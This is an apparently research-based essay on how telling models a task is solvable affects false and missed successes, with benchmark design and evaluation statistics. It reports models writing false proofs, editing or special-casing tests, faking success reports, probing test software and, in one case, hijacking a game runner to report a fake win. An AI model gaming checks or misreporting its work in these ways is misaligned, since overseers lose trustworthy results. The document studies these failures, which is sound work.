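Telling a model that a task can be done can correct undue pessimism, but only if the task really can be done. If it can't, a model that relies on the statement may write a false proof, solve an easier problem or exploit the grader. These are false successes, in which the model claims to have done a task it hasn't done. The opposite error is a missed success, where the model could have solved the task but gave up or never tried. A prompt that reduces one kind of error can increase the other.

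### Proofs of false theorems

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked eleven models to prove 501 false theorems. They had a model alter problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that each became false but still sounded plausible. For example, one problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. An International Mathematical Olympiad medalist then checked the altered problems.

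GPT-5 did best but claimed to prove 28.5% of the false theorems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.1%. The models accepted false statements more often when the original problems were too hard for them. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47% when it couldn't. Testers are most likely to tell a model that a solution exists when a problem is at the edge of its ability, where a false assurance would do the most harm.

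Petrov and colleagues also asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false theorem, and it complied in 97.7% of cases. The request therefore largely determined which side the model argued. This doesn't show that the model could identify the correct side, since both requests specified the conclusion. Telling models to check the problem before solving it reduced false proofs, by 34 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1, but didn't eliminate them.

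The best models of late 2026 do far better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that now uses claims refuted by recent research papers. The prompt asks the model to try to prove the claim. GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses to the August edition. In 77 it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said it could not prove it.

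A model could get the same result by never claiming to prove anything. To rule this out, Dekoninck and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol true versions of the September statements as well:

| GPT-6.1 Sol's response | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 66% | 2% |
| Admits an incomplete proof | 32% | 46% |
| Rejects the statement | 2% | 52% |

These are counts of claimed proofs, so some of the proofs of true statements may contain errors. But the model claimed a proof far more often when one existed.

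Other current models are less reliable. A model that always says it can't prove the statement gets two thirds of the marks on BrokenArXiv. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78%, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 40%, which is less than it would have got by giving that answer every time.

"Try to prove" is also weaker than a statement that a proof exists, and firmer wording might mislead models more. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open-weight models factual questions and a wrong answer that the user supposedly believed. Wrong answers reduced accuracy least when the user sounded unsure and most when the user presented the answer as a shared belief ("we think"), which cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. Recalling a fact is very different from searching for a proof, so this is only indirect evidence about feasibility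 statements.

### Answers to a different problem

A model can write a correct proof that solves an easier problem than the one it was given. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one AI agent writes a proof and another criticises it. They ran it on 30 open problems that mathematicians had sent them, and received expert reviews of 21 results. Reviewers judged five to be complete solutions and found no false claim to have solved the stated problem. But two of the results correctly solved only easier versions of the problems. The critic is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake because it reads the problem the same way as the agent that wrote the proof.

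Models sometimes knowingly change a problem. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 mechanics problems, each in a valid and a physically impossible version. In one impossible version, a gauge shows the end of a beam moving down, although the other data imply that it must move up. Models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

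Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply would notice the change, but a program reading only the status would miss it.

Models can report false successes even when the prompt is neutral. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and asked GPT models to prove or refute them, allowing "unresolved" as an answer. The models claimed to have settled 125. Some of the 70 proposed counterexamples relied on gaps in a conjecture's wording, for example by using a graph with a single point, a case the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. Insisting on a resolution might encourage more of these counterexamples,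 but Jenne and colleagues did not test this.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Programming tasks also let a model satisfy the tests without doing the work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. For instance, a specification might imply that a function returns 2 for some input while the test requires 3. They told the models to follow the specification, so any run that passed the altered tests must have violated that instruction.

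GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects when a single expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests, despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, or that counted its own calls so it could return different outputs for the same input. One GPT-5 solution redefined equality so that a value equalled any piece of text.

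In a set of shorter programming problems, the prompt's wording greatly affected how often models cheated. The loosest prompt told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which implies that they can do both. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5's cheating rate was as high as 92% with looser wording and only 1% with the strictest. For o3, it fell from above 85% to 33%. Scores on the original, solvable problems did not change significantly, so the stricter prompt prevented false successes here with little or no loss of real ones.

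The effect was smaller on the software projects, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. These models date from 2025. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect results on false theorems don't show how newer models behave when they can edit the tests.

### Bugs that someone has already fixed

A bug report also implies there is something to fix. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 real bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix, so the right response was to leave the code alone. With only the bug report as a prompt, agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness.

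The researchers then compared four instructions on two models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

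Asking the agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the prompt also presented doing nothing as an acceptable result. Extra reasoning made much less difference. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed its rate from 61.5% to 65.8%, which was not statistically significant. The agents' transcripts support this, because some agents realised that the bug was gone and changed the code anyway.

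### How checking changes the cost

False claims matter less when a tester can identify them cheaply. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks are solvable and the tester does not know which. With a neutral prompt, the model solves 30% of the solvable tasks and falsely claims success on 5% of the impossible ones. A feasibility statement raises these rates to 50% and 30%. To keep the example simple, every claim about a solvable task is correct. All of these figures are illustrative:

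| | Neutral prompt | Feasibility statement |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 6 | 10 |
| False claims | 4 | 24 |
| Share of claims that are true | 60% | 29% |
| Checking by experts, 10 hours per claim | 100 hours | 340 hours |
| Checking by a program, 1 minute per claim | 10 minutes | 34 minutes |

If a reliable program checks the claims, the feasibility statement is clearly worthwhile, since it gives four more successes for 24 more minutes of checking. If experts check them instead, those four successes take 240 more hours, or 60 hours each. Experts can also make mistakes. If they wrongly accept one false claim in ten, the tester will report about 12 successes when there are really 10.

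The result depends heavily on how many tasks are solvable. If 80 of the 100 tasks were solvable, the same rates would give 16 extra successes for 210 extra hours of expert time, or about 13 hours per extra success. The result also depends on the model. At GPT-6.1 Sol's measured rates of 66% and 2%, the original 100 tasks would produce about 13 claims about solvable tasks and one or two about impossible ones.

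A program that runs an attack against fresh secrets comes close to the ideal checker, if the model can't tamper with it or find a flaw in it. In ImpossibleBench, the models could see and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also lost some of their legitimate performance. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, though not from writing code tailored to them. Using another model to look for cheating was less dependable. Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the shorter problems but only 42% to 65% on the software projects.

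Formal proofs filter out mathematical errors, and BrokenArXiv's sister benchmark uses a tool that also prevents models from altering the statement they must prove. But a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If a conjecture is stated without excluding the graph with one point, for example, the checker will accept a formal proof that this graph refutes it.

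People still have to do most of the work of checking an informal argument. The AES attack, for example, took hundreds of hours to verify. AI reviewers can reduce the load, but they sometimes accept flawed proofs and reject sound ones. On one problem in the second First Proof challenge, ProofCouncil's critic accepted a proof that human referees rejected because a central claim had no support. On another, it rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. In the study of 200 conjectures, AI reviewers passed 84% of the 125 claimed resolutions, which leaves about 105 for experts to check.

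Models also seem to make more false claims of success where checking is weak. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that false claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures on simulated airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. In a telecom setting, where the simulated user could verify the result, the share was 3%. The settings differ in other ways, so the user's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

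### Leaving room for an honest failure

A prompt can say that a solution exists and still ask the model to admit if it doesn't find one, since the model could miss a solution that exists. Reporting that the task is impossible is harder for the model, because that means contradicting the prompt.

There is good evidence that giving models an explicit option to stop reduces false successes. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a run by flagging a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

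The format of the report also affects how often models falsely claim success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote reports on 100 tasks after a necessary tool had failed. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the reports falsely claimed success. An instruction to be open about limitations lowered this to 9.3%, and a required format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action lowered it to 0.8%. But every task was blocked, so the results can't show whether the format would also make models report failure on tasks they had completed.

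Yang and Wang did include solvable tasks. They replaced the "cannot solve" status with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason:

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, before → after | Valid problems solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
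| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new format. For Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, the increase in rejected impossible problems was much larger than this loss, but Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve because it already rejected most of them. Each figure comes from one run. Opus 5's jump from 12 to 30 rejections probably exaggerates the benefit, because it had rejected between 23 and 29 impossible problems in earlier runs with the original format.

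Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar drawback. Their best instruction did not reduce the number of ordinary bugs that agents fixed, but agents did worse with it on 150 bugs to which the researchers had applied an incorrect or incomplete fix. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 81% of these cases, up from 71% with the bug report only, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 94%, up from 77%. An agent that sees a plausible fix and has permission to stop may not check closely enough whether the fix works.

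Some models make poor use of permission to decline a question. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, told open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that a question might lack necessary information and that they should decline to answer if it did. The reasoning models still recognised unanswerable questions less reliably than both people and versions of the same models without reasoning training.

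None of these experiments combined an explicit feasibility statement with an explicit way to report failure. The prompt from Son and colleagues came closest. It made models engage with open problems while admitting gaps, but it did not say that the problems were solvable. A direct test would use solvable and impossible tasks with four prompts: the feasibility statement alone, the option to report failure alone, both, and neither. If the prompt with both kept most of the true successes that the feasibility statement adds, but few of the false claims it adds, testers could use feasibility statements even where checking takes a lot of work.

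## How a benchmark's instructions, time limits and tools shape its scores

Fluri and colleagues included a feasibility statement in every CryptanalysisBench task, even those on ciphers that are probably secure. They published the whole prompt and measured how scores changed when models had more time or a copy of a published attack. Readers can therefore consider the prompt's wording alongside other choices that affect a score.

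### Design and scores

The 191 tasks, released in July 2026, cover six kinds of cryptographic scheme, including block ciphers, hash functions and digital signatures. The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and the second has 142 with either no known attack or only attacks too slow to run.

Most second-tier schemes are too strong for a model to break in their original form, so the researchers also made weakened versions at three levels of difficulty, for example with fewer rounds or shorter keys. Claude Opus 4.8 helped design many of these, and some contained accidental flaws. Eight or nine of each model's wins came from such flaws.

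The grading program has to run each attack, so it can't give credit for one that no computer could finish. Seven-round AES is one of the targets, and the attack on it that Anthropic published would score zero on this benchmark.

A scheme counts as broken if either of a model's two runs succeeded:

| Model | First tier (of 49) | Second tier, any version (of 142) | Second tier, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
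| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |

Some of these wins came from coding errors rather than the scheme's design. In the first tier, about 78% of each model's wins came from real weaknesses in the scheme and the rest from bugs in the reference code. In the second tier, the five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, ten of them because of coding errors. Only two of the 14 had a design flaw. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently recovered the full key of one, SpoC. Mythos 5 broke the other, KINDI, and exposed an error in its published security proof.

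### The system prompt

Much of the prompt explains tools and file formats, but it opens with an argument that the work is legitimate. Fluri and colleagues tell the model that the schemes are public, that nobody's real keys or data are at risk and that the results help cryptographers. They compare a model that refuses the task to a chemistry student who won't titrate an acid. They presumably included this argument to get models to attempt the task more often, since a model could mistake it for a request to help an attacker.

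None of the failures the researchers describe is a refusal, but they had no runs without this passage, so it may not have been necessary. Even with it, safeguards blocked the tests of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and the researchers left both models out of the results. Recording zeros would have made both look worse at cryptanalysis than GLM-5.2 when their ability hadn't been tested.

Later in the prompt, the researchers state that "It is possible to break this algorithm", and to do so efficiently. This is true of every first-tier scheme, but they could not know whether it was true of most second-tier schemes. Earlier in the same prompt, they describe some targets as "still considered secure today", so the model's own instructions contain a reason to doubt the assurance.

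The prompt's assurance that an attack was feasible has since turned out to be correct for a few schemes, although nobody knew this when the researchers wrote it. In November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax tested an internal model on the second tier with the same setup. The model found practical attacks on several full-strength schemes that previously had no known practical attacks. For the hash function Waterfall-256, it produced collisions, which are different inputs with the same output, in 0.045 seconds. In the original two-hour tests, Mythos 5 had broken Waterfall only in weakened form.

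The researchers also use the prompt to urge models on, warning that the solution won't be easy and telling a model that hasn't yet won a game, "you are not done". They let a model raise concerns about a faulty task but never offer "no attack found" as an acceptable result. Zhong and colleagues and Gloaguen and colleagues both found that offering such an option reduced false successes. Here the automatic check keeps false successes out of the score, but some models still produce them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which broke none of the 49 first-tier schemes, often declared a task complete after submitting an answer such as an all-zero key.

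Another instruction is to work from first principles and not recall attacks from training. The researchers wanted to measure discovery, but most first-tier attacks are old and well documented. Some models clearly noticed the instruction. On a scheme called TRIAD, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed, "But I must work from first principles", and still broke the scheme. But Opus 4.8 recognised another scheme, RLCE-KEM, named the published attack and reimplemented it. Fluri and colleagues note that the instruction may also lead models to present remembered attacks as their own derivations.

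Whether to tell a model to ignore the literature depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could do with a model should let it use everything it remembers, as an attacker would. But remembered results can also lead a model to give up too early. On the signature scheme AIMer, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled published estimates of how difficult an attack would be and abandoned an approach that worked for Opus 4.8. An instruction to ignore the literature might help in such cases.

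The researchers used this prompt in all their experiments and changed only its resource limits. They report no test of other wordings, so the effect of each passage on the scores is unknown.

### Attacks on the test itself

On full-strength schemes, the models usually concluded that the design was secure. Most then spent the remaining time looking for holes in the test software. GPT-5.5 was the most aggressive and ran hundreds of scripted sessions for each idea. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the games and created a fake one that reported a win, and the grader accepted it.

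Hours spent this way don't count as an attempt at the assigned task, because the model is working on a different one. The feasibility statement may encourage this. If a model believes an efficient break exists but can't find one in the mathematics, the test software is an obvious place to look next. The models in ImpossibleBench did something similar when they could not pass the tests honestly.

But the feasibility statement can't fully explain the probing. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 also looked for bugs in the test software on first-tier schemes, where a genuine attack was available. Opus 4.8 had the same prompt, but on full-strength schemes it built its own copy of the cipher, tried a real attack on it and reported that it had not found a break. Running the same schemes without the statement would show how much of the probing it causes.

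### Two hours and sixteen hours

The models in the main tests had two hours to develop each attack. Fluri and colleagues reran Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark with sixteen hours per attack. First-tier wins rose from 42 to 47. In the second tier, counting each version of a scheme as a separate task, wins rose from 119 to 164, as 57 losses became wins and 12 wins became losses.

The researchers attributed the 12 new losses to chance. Chance probably also produced some of the 57 new wins, but if it were the main cause, new wins and new losses would have been about equally common.

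In roughly 49 of the 57 cases, the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run. It needed the extra time to find a faster method, finish a search or debug its code. On the DME scheme, it had derived the attack within two hours but had not programmed it, and the finished version runs in seconds. None of the five models had broken SIKE in two hours, but a longer run broke it after 8.9 hours. A lack of willingness doesn't explain these failures, so a more encouraging prompt would probably not have prevented them.

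Given sixteen hours, the model broke all but two of the first-tier schemes, so better wording could barely raise that score. It left many more second-tier tasks unsolved. Some of these may have no practical attack, but in a meaningful fraction of the failures the model had found a real break and failed to turn it into a working script.

The condition with more working time also had a higher limit on how long the finished attack script could run, so some slow attacks became acceptable. The prompt states both limits in seconds, so its wording changed too. A model told it has sixteen hours may choose a more ambitious plan from the start. In the AgentTime experiments, a stated duration alone made some models work much longer.

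Elapsed time is also a rough measure of effort. The researchers ran as many tasks in parallel as they could, and they warn that overloading the connection to a model slows the model down. A model may therefore do less thinking in two hours on a busy connection than on a quiet one.

### Access to a published attack

In another experiment, the researchers added a description of the known attack, usually a research paper, to the files for each first-tier task. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 wins to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. Opus 4.8 gained the most because it had often chosen needlessly hard targets, which the paper helped it avoid. The other two had failed more often at programming the attack, and a paper helps little with that.

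In close to half of the tasks that the models solved with the paper available, they never opened it. Sonnet 5 once called it "a leaked solution artifact" and broke the scheme without it. That is a reasonable response to the prompt, in which the researchers forbid searching for solutions and ask the model not to recall any. The experiment therefore measured how much the paper helped under instructions that discouraged its use, and it might have helped more if the prompt had allowed the models to use it.

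The gains of two and three tasks for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are also small enough to be luck. Single outcomes can be uneven. On AIMer, the researchers varied the task's difficulty by changing how much data the attacker could collect, and Mythos 5 succeeded at two of the tighter limits but failed with unlimited data. Any attack that works with little data also works with more, so the failure must have come from the model's choice of method or how it carried that method out.

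### Memory settings in ARC-AGI-3

Fluri and colleagues used the same harness for every model, so their results don't show how much the harness contributed. ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence. It is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that agents must learn to play without being given the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored only 13.3% on the public games.

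OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the model's memory. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises earlier messages when the history gets too long. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

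The model did better with less thinking per game because it no longer repeated work it had already done. A tester who saw only the 13.3% score might have tried encouragement or a larger budget, but neither would have restored the missing memory. OpenAI reports that both settings helped but gives no separate score for each.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the same model's score on the public games to 95.35% without changing its weights. In their harness, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. They reran games that scored below 80, this time with a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Because the model got new tools, instructions on how to work and extra attempts, the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

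The organisation that runs the benchmark later varied two things together. For ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the testers ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores on a partly private set of games:

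| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter added about 60 points at medium effort but only 36 at maximum. Raising effort from medium to maximum added 24 points in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none. More reasoning appears to have partly compensated for the missing memory. However, scores near 100% have little room to rise, so reasoning might still help with the adapter on harder games.

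A widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is misleading because, according to Constantin, the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what to measure. ARC Prize wanted a simple harness that treats every company's model alike and makes weaknesses easy to see. OpenAI argues that its settings better match how people use its models, which it trains to keep their earlier reasoning. OpenAI has the better case if the goal is to estimate what a model can do, since its settings are realistic and available to customers. But a harness that suits one company's models is a poor basis for ranking models from several companies, unless each gets an equally suitable one.

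ARC Prize now treats the two harnesses as separate test conditions. The score gap between them has persisted in newer models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

None of these comparisons isolates framing, but the testers could do so by telling the agents how they will be scored. The agents currently don't know this, so they have no particular reason to save actions. Telling them might raise their scores without any change in tools, memory or time.

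### Separating wording from time, tools and memory

Changing only the prompt gives a clean comparison, but the result may hold only for the chosen time limit and harness. An invented example shows the problem:

| Prompt | 2 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 25% |
| With a feasibility statement | 23% | 45% |

Compared with the neutral prompt and a two-hour limit, adding only the feasibility statement raises the score by 3 points, and adding only the extra time raises it by 5. Adding both raises it by 25, which is 17 more than the sum of the separate effects. This could happen if agents with the neutral prompt stop early and leave the extra time unused, while agents with the feasibility statement keep working but need more than two hours to finish. A tester who changed one thing at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

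Statisticians call the extra 17 points an interaction, and a test of every combination a factorial experiment. The Astra table shows one with two factors, reasoning effort and harness. In the reopened sessions of the OpenFrontiers tests, the wording and the working time changed together, so there are results with neither change and with both, but not for either change alone.

Two settings each for wording, time, tools and memory give 16 combinations. CryptanalysisBench has about 140 second-tier schemes in the easiest weakened version. Running each scheme once in every combination would take about 2,240 runs and, with time limits of two and sixteen hours, up to about 20,000 hours of agent time. Testing only wording and time would take about 560 runs and up to about 5,000 hours. Each run uses one setting of every factor, so it helps to estimate the effects of all of them.

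Changing one factor without changing another is hard. If the prompt states the time limit, lengthening the limit also changes the prompt's wording. The tester can leave the limit out of the prompt or vary the stated limit and the real one separately. Cognition did something like the latter when it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a much larger context window than it let the model use.

Giving a model a tool also changes its prompt, because the model needs instructions to use the tool. A tester who adds a planning program and a paragraph about careful planning should also try the paragraph without the program. Otherwise, the tester could credit the program with a gain that came from the advice. Permissions need to match as well, so that a model doesn't ignore a file because it thinks opening it would be cheating.

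The way a harness manages memory affects how long the model can see the prompt's wording. A harness that drops the oldest messages may eventually drop a feasibility statement from the start of the session, while one that summarises the history may keep it. The tester should check what text the model can still see late in a run, or they could mistake a difference in memory for a prompt that gradually stops working.

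Testers can't tell from the final score alone how a prompt had its effect, so they also need to record whether each run worked on the assigned task, how long it continued, whether it attacked the test software and whether it falsely claimed success. Suppose the feasibility statement raises the attempt rate on first-tier schemes but only increases probing of the test software on the full-strength schemes in the second tier. The benefit in the first tier and the harm in the second could then cancel out in the average score.

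The weakened second-tier schemes would suit such an experiment because the score could still rise or fall. With sixteen hours, Mythos 5 broke between 22% and 49% of them, depending on difficulty.

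## How many runs an estimate needs

Anyone who compares prompts or harnesses has to allow for luck, because a model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve reported issues in real software. They ran the full set ten times with each combination of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, for 60,000 task attempts in total. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst.

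### Why identical prompts give different results

Models normally choose each token partly at random. A temperature of zero should remove this randomness, but the scores varied about as much at that setting. One cause, according to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (quoted in Willison, 2025), is that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. A different batch size can slightly change how numbers round, and this occasionally changes which token is most likely.

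One different token can then change the rest of a run. In one task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Runs generally diverged within the first 1% of their length.

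Setting the temperature to zero can also lower the score. One model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness, so a tester who chose zero to reduce variation between runs would have underestimated the model.

Results vary much more on some tasks than on others. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the same setup five times on each of 32 combinations of task and simulated user. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall score had a standard deviation of only about one point on a 100-point scale. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. An average over many tasks can therefore be fairly reliable after one run, even though a result on a single task, such as a cipher or an open problem, is not.

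### Average success and success at least once

The average success rate, or pass@1, matters most to someone who will rely on a single attempt. Pass@k is more relevant for judging whether an attacker could break a cipher with a model's help, because the attacker can try again and needs only one success.

A tester can't work out an agent's pass@5, the share of tasks it solves at least once in five attempts, from its average score alone. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once and almost none all five times. Instead, it could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

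The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For a task with n runs and c successes, it is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. With ten runs, one success and k = 2, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 36/45, or 0.20.

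This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average would approach the true value if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times. Putting the observed 10% success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.10)² instead gives 0.19, but estimates made this way are too low on average. The unbiased estimator works only if n is at least as large as k. For a benchmark, the tester applies it to each task and then averages the results.

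A high pass@k is less useful when checking is expensive, because an expert who receives 100 proofs still has to find the correct one.

### When successes are rare

If the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This table shows how quickly the number of runs grows as p falls:

| Success rate per run | Chance of a success in 2 runs | Chance of a success in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
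|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 36% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 9.75% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 299 |

If a capability appears in 5% of runs, two runs will miss it about nine times in ten. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs 59 runs. At $100,000 each, roughly the cost of the AES project, those runs would cost $5.9 million. Stopping at the first success would cut the average to about 19 runs, or $1.9 million, but the tester would still need the full $5.9 million available.

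The same formula shows that a few failures rule out little. If the true success rate were 78%, two runs would both fail about 5% of the time, so after two failures the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 78%. The bound falls to 26% after ten failures and 5% after 59. After more than about ten failures with no successes, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

### Confidence intervals for a handful of runs

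A confidence interval adds a lower limit as well. A method for 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true success rate in 95% of repeated experiments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI researchers to report such uncertainty and recommended a standard formula, in which p is the observed success rate and n the number of results:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed how badly it can go wrong with few results. After ten failures out of ten, for example, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that the model can never succeed. Two alternatives, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, avoid this:

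| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 66% | 0% to 84% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 19% to 81% |

The Clopper–Pearson limit for two failures is higher than the earlier 78% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.

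In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the normal approximation was still slightly overconfident with 100 questions: its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method over Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are usually wider than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated samples of 15 to 100 and also favours Wilson for pass/fail results. Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the observed results, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. If all ten runs fail, for instance, every draw is a failure and the interval has zero width.

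Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Many tests of hard tasks have fewer runs, and for these the wider Clopper–Pearson interval is safer. For two failures in two runs, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of a 66% success rate, but a model with that rate would still fail both runs about 12% of the time.

Comparing two prompts takes even more runs. If the test of the AES wording suggested earlier used ten runs per wording and the old wording never succeeded, the new one would still need at least five successes for the difference to be statistically significant. This threshold comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

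Large benchmarks can detect smaller differences because each pass covers many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an improvement of 10 percentage points would usually show up after a single pass through their 500 tasks. Detecting an improvement of 2 points would take about nine passes with each agent, and detecting 1 point would take 36.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Running 20 tasks 20 times each produces 400 results, but they are less informative than results from 400 different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated this case in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, with an average success rate of 48%. When they treated all 400 results as independent, the margin of error was about 5 percentage points. When they accounted for there being only 20 tasks, it was about 14 points, because a different set of 20 tasks might have been much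 easier or harder.

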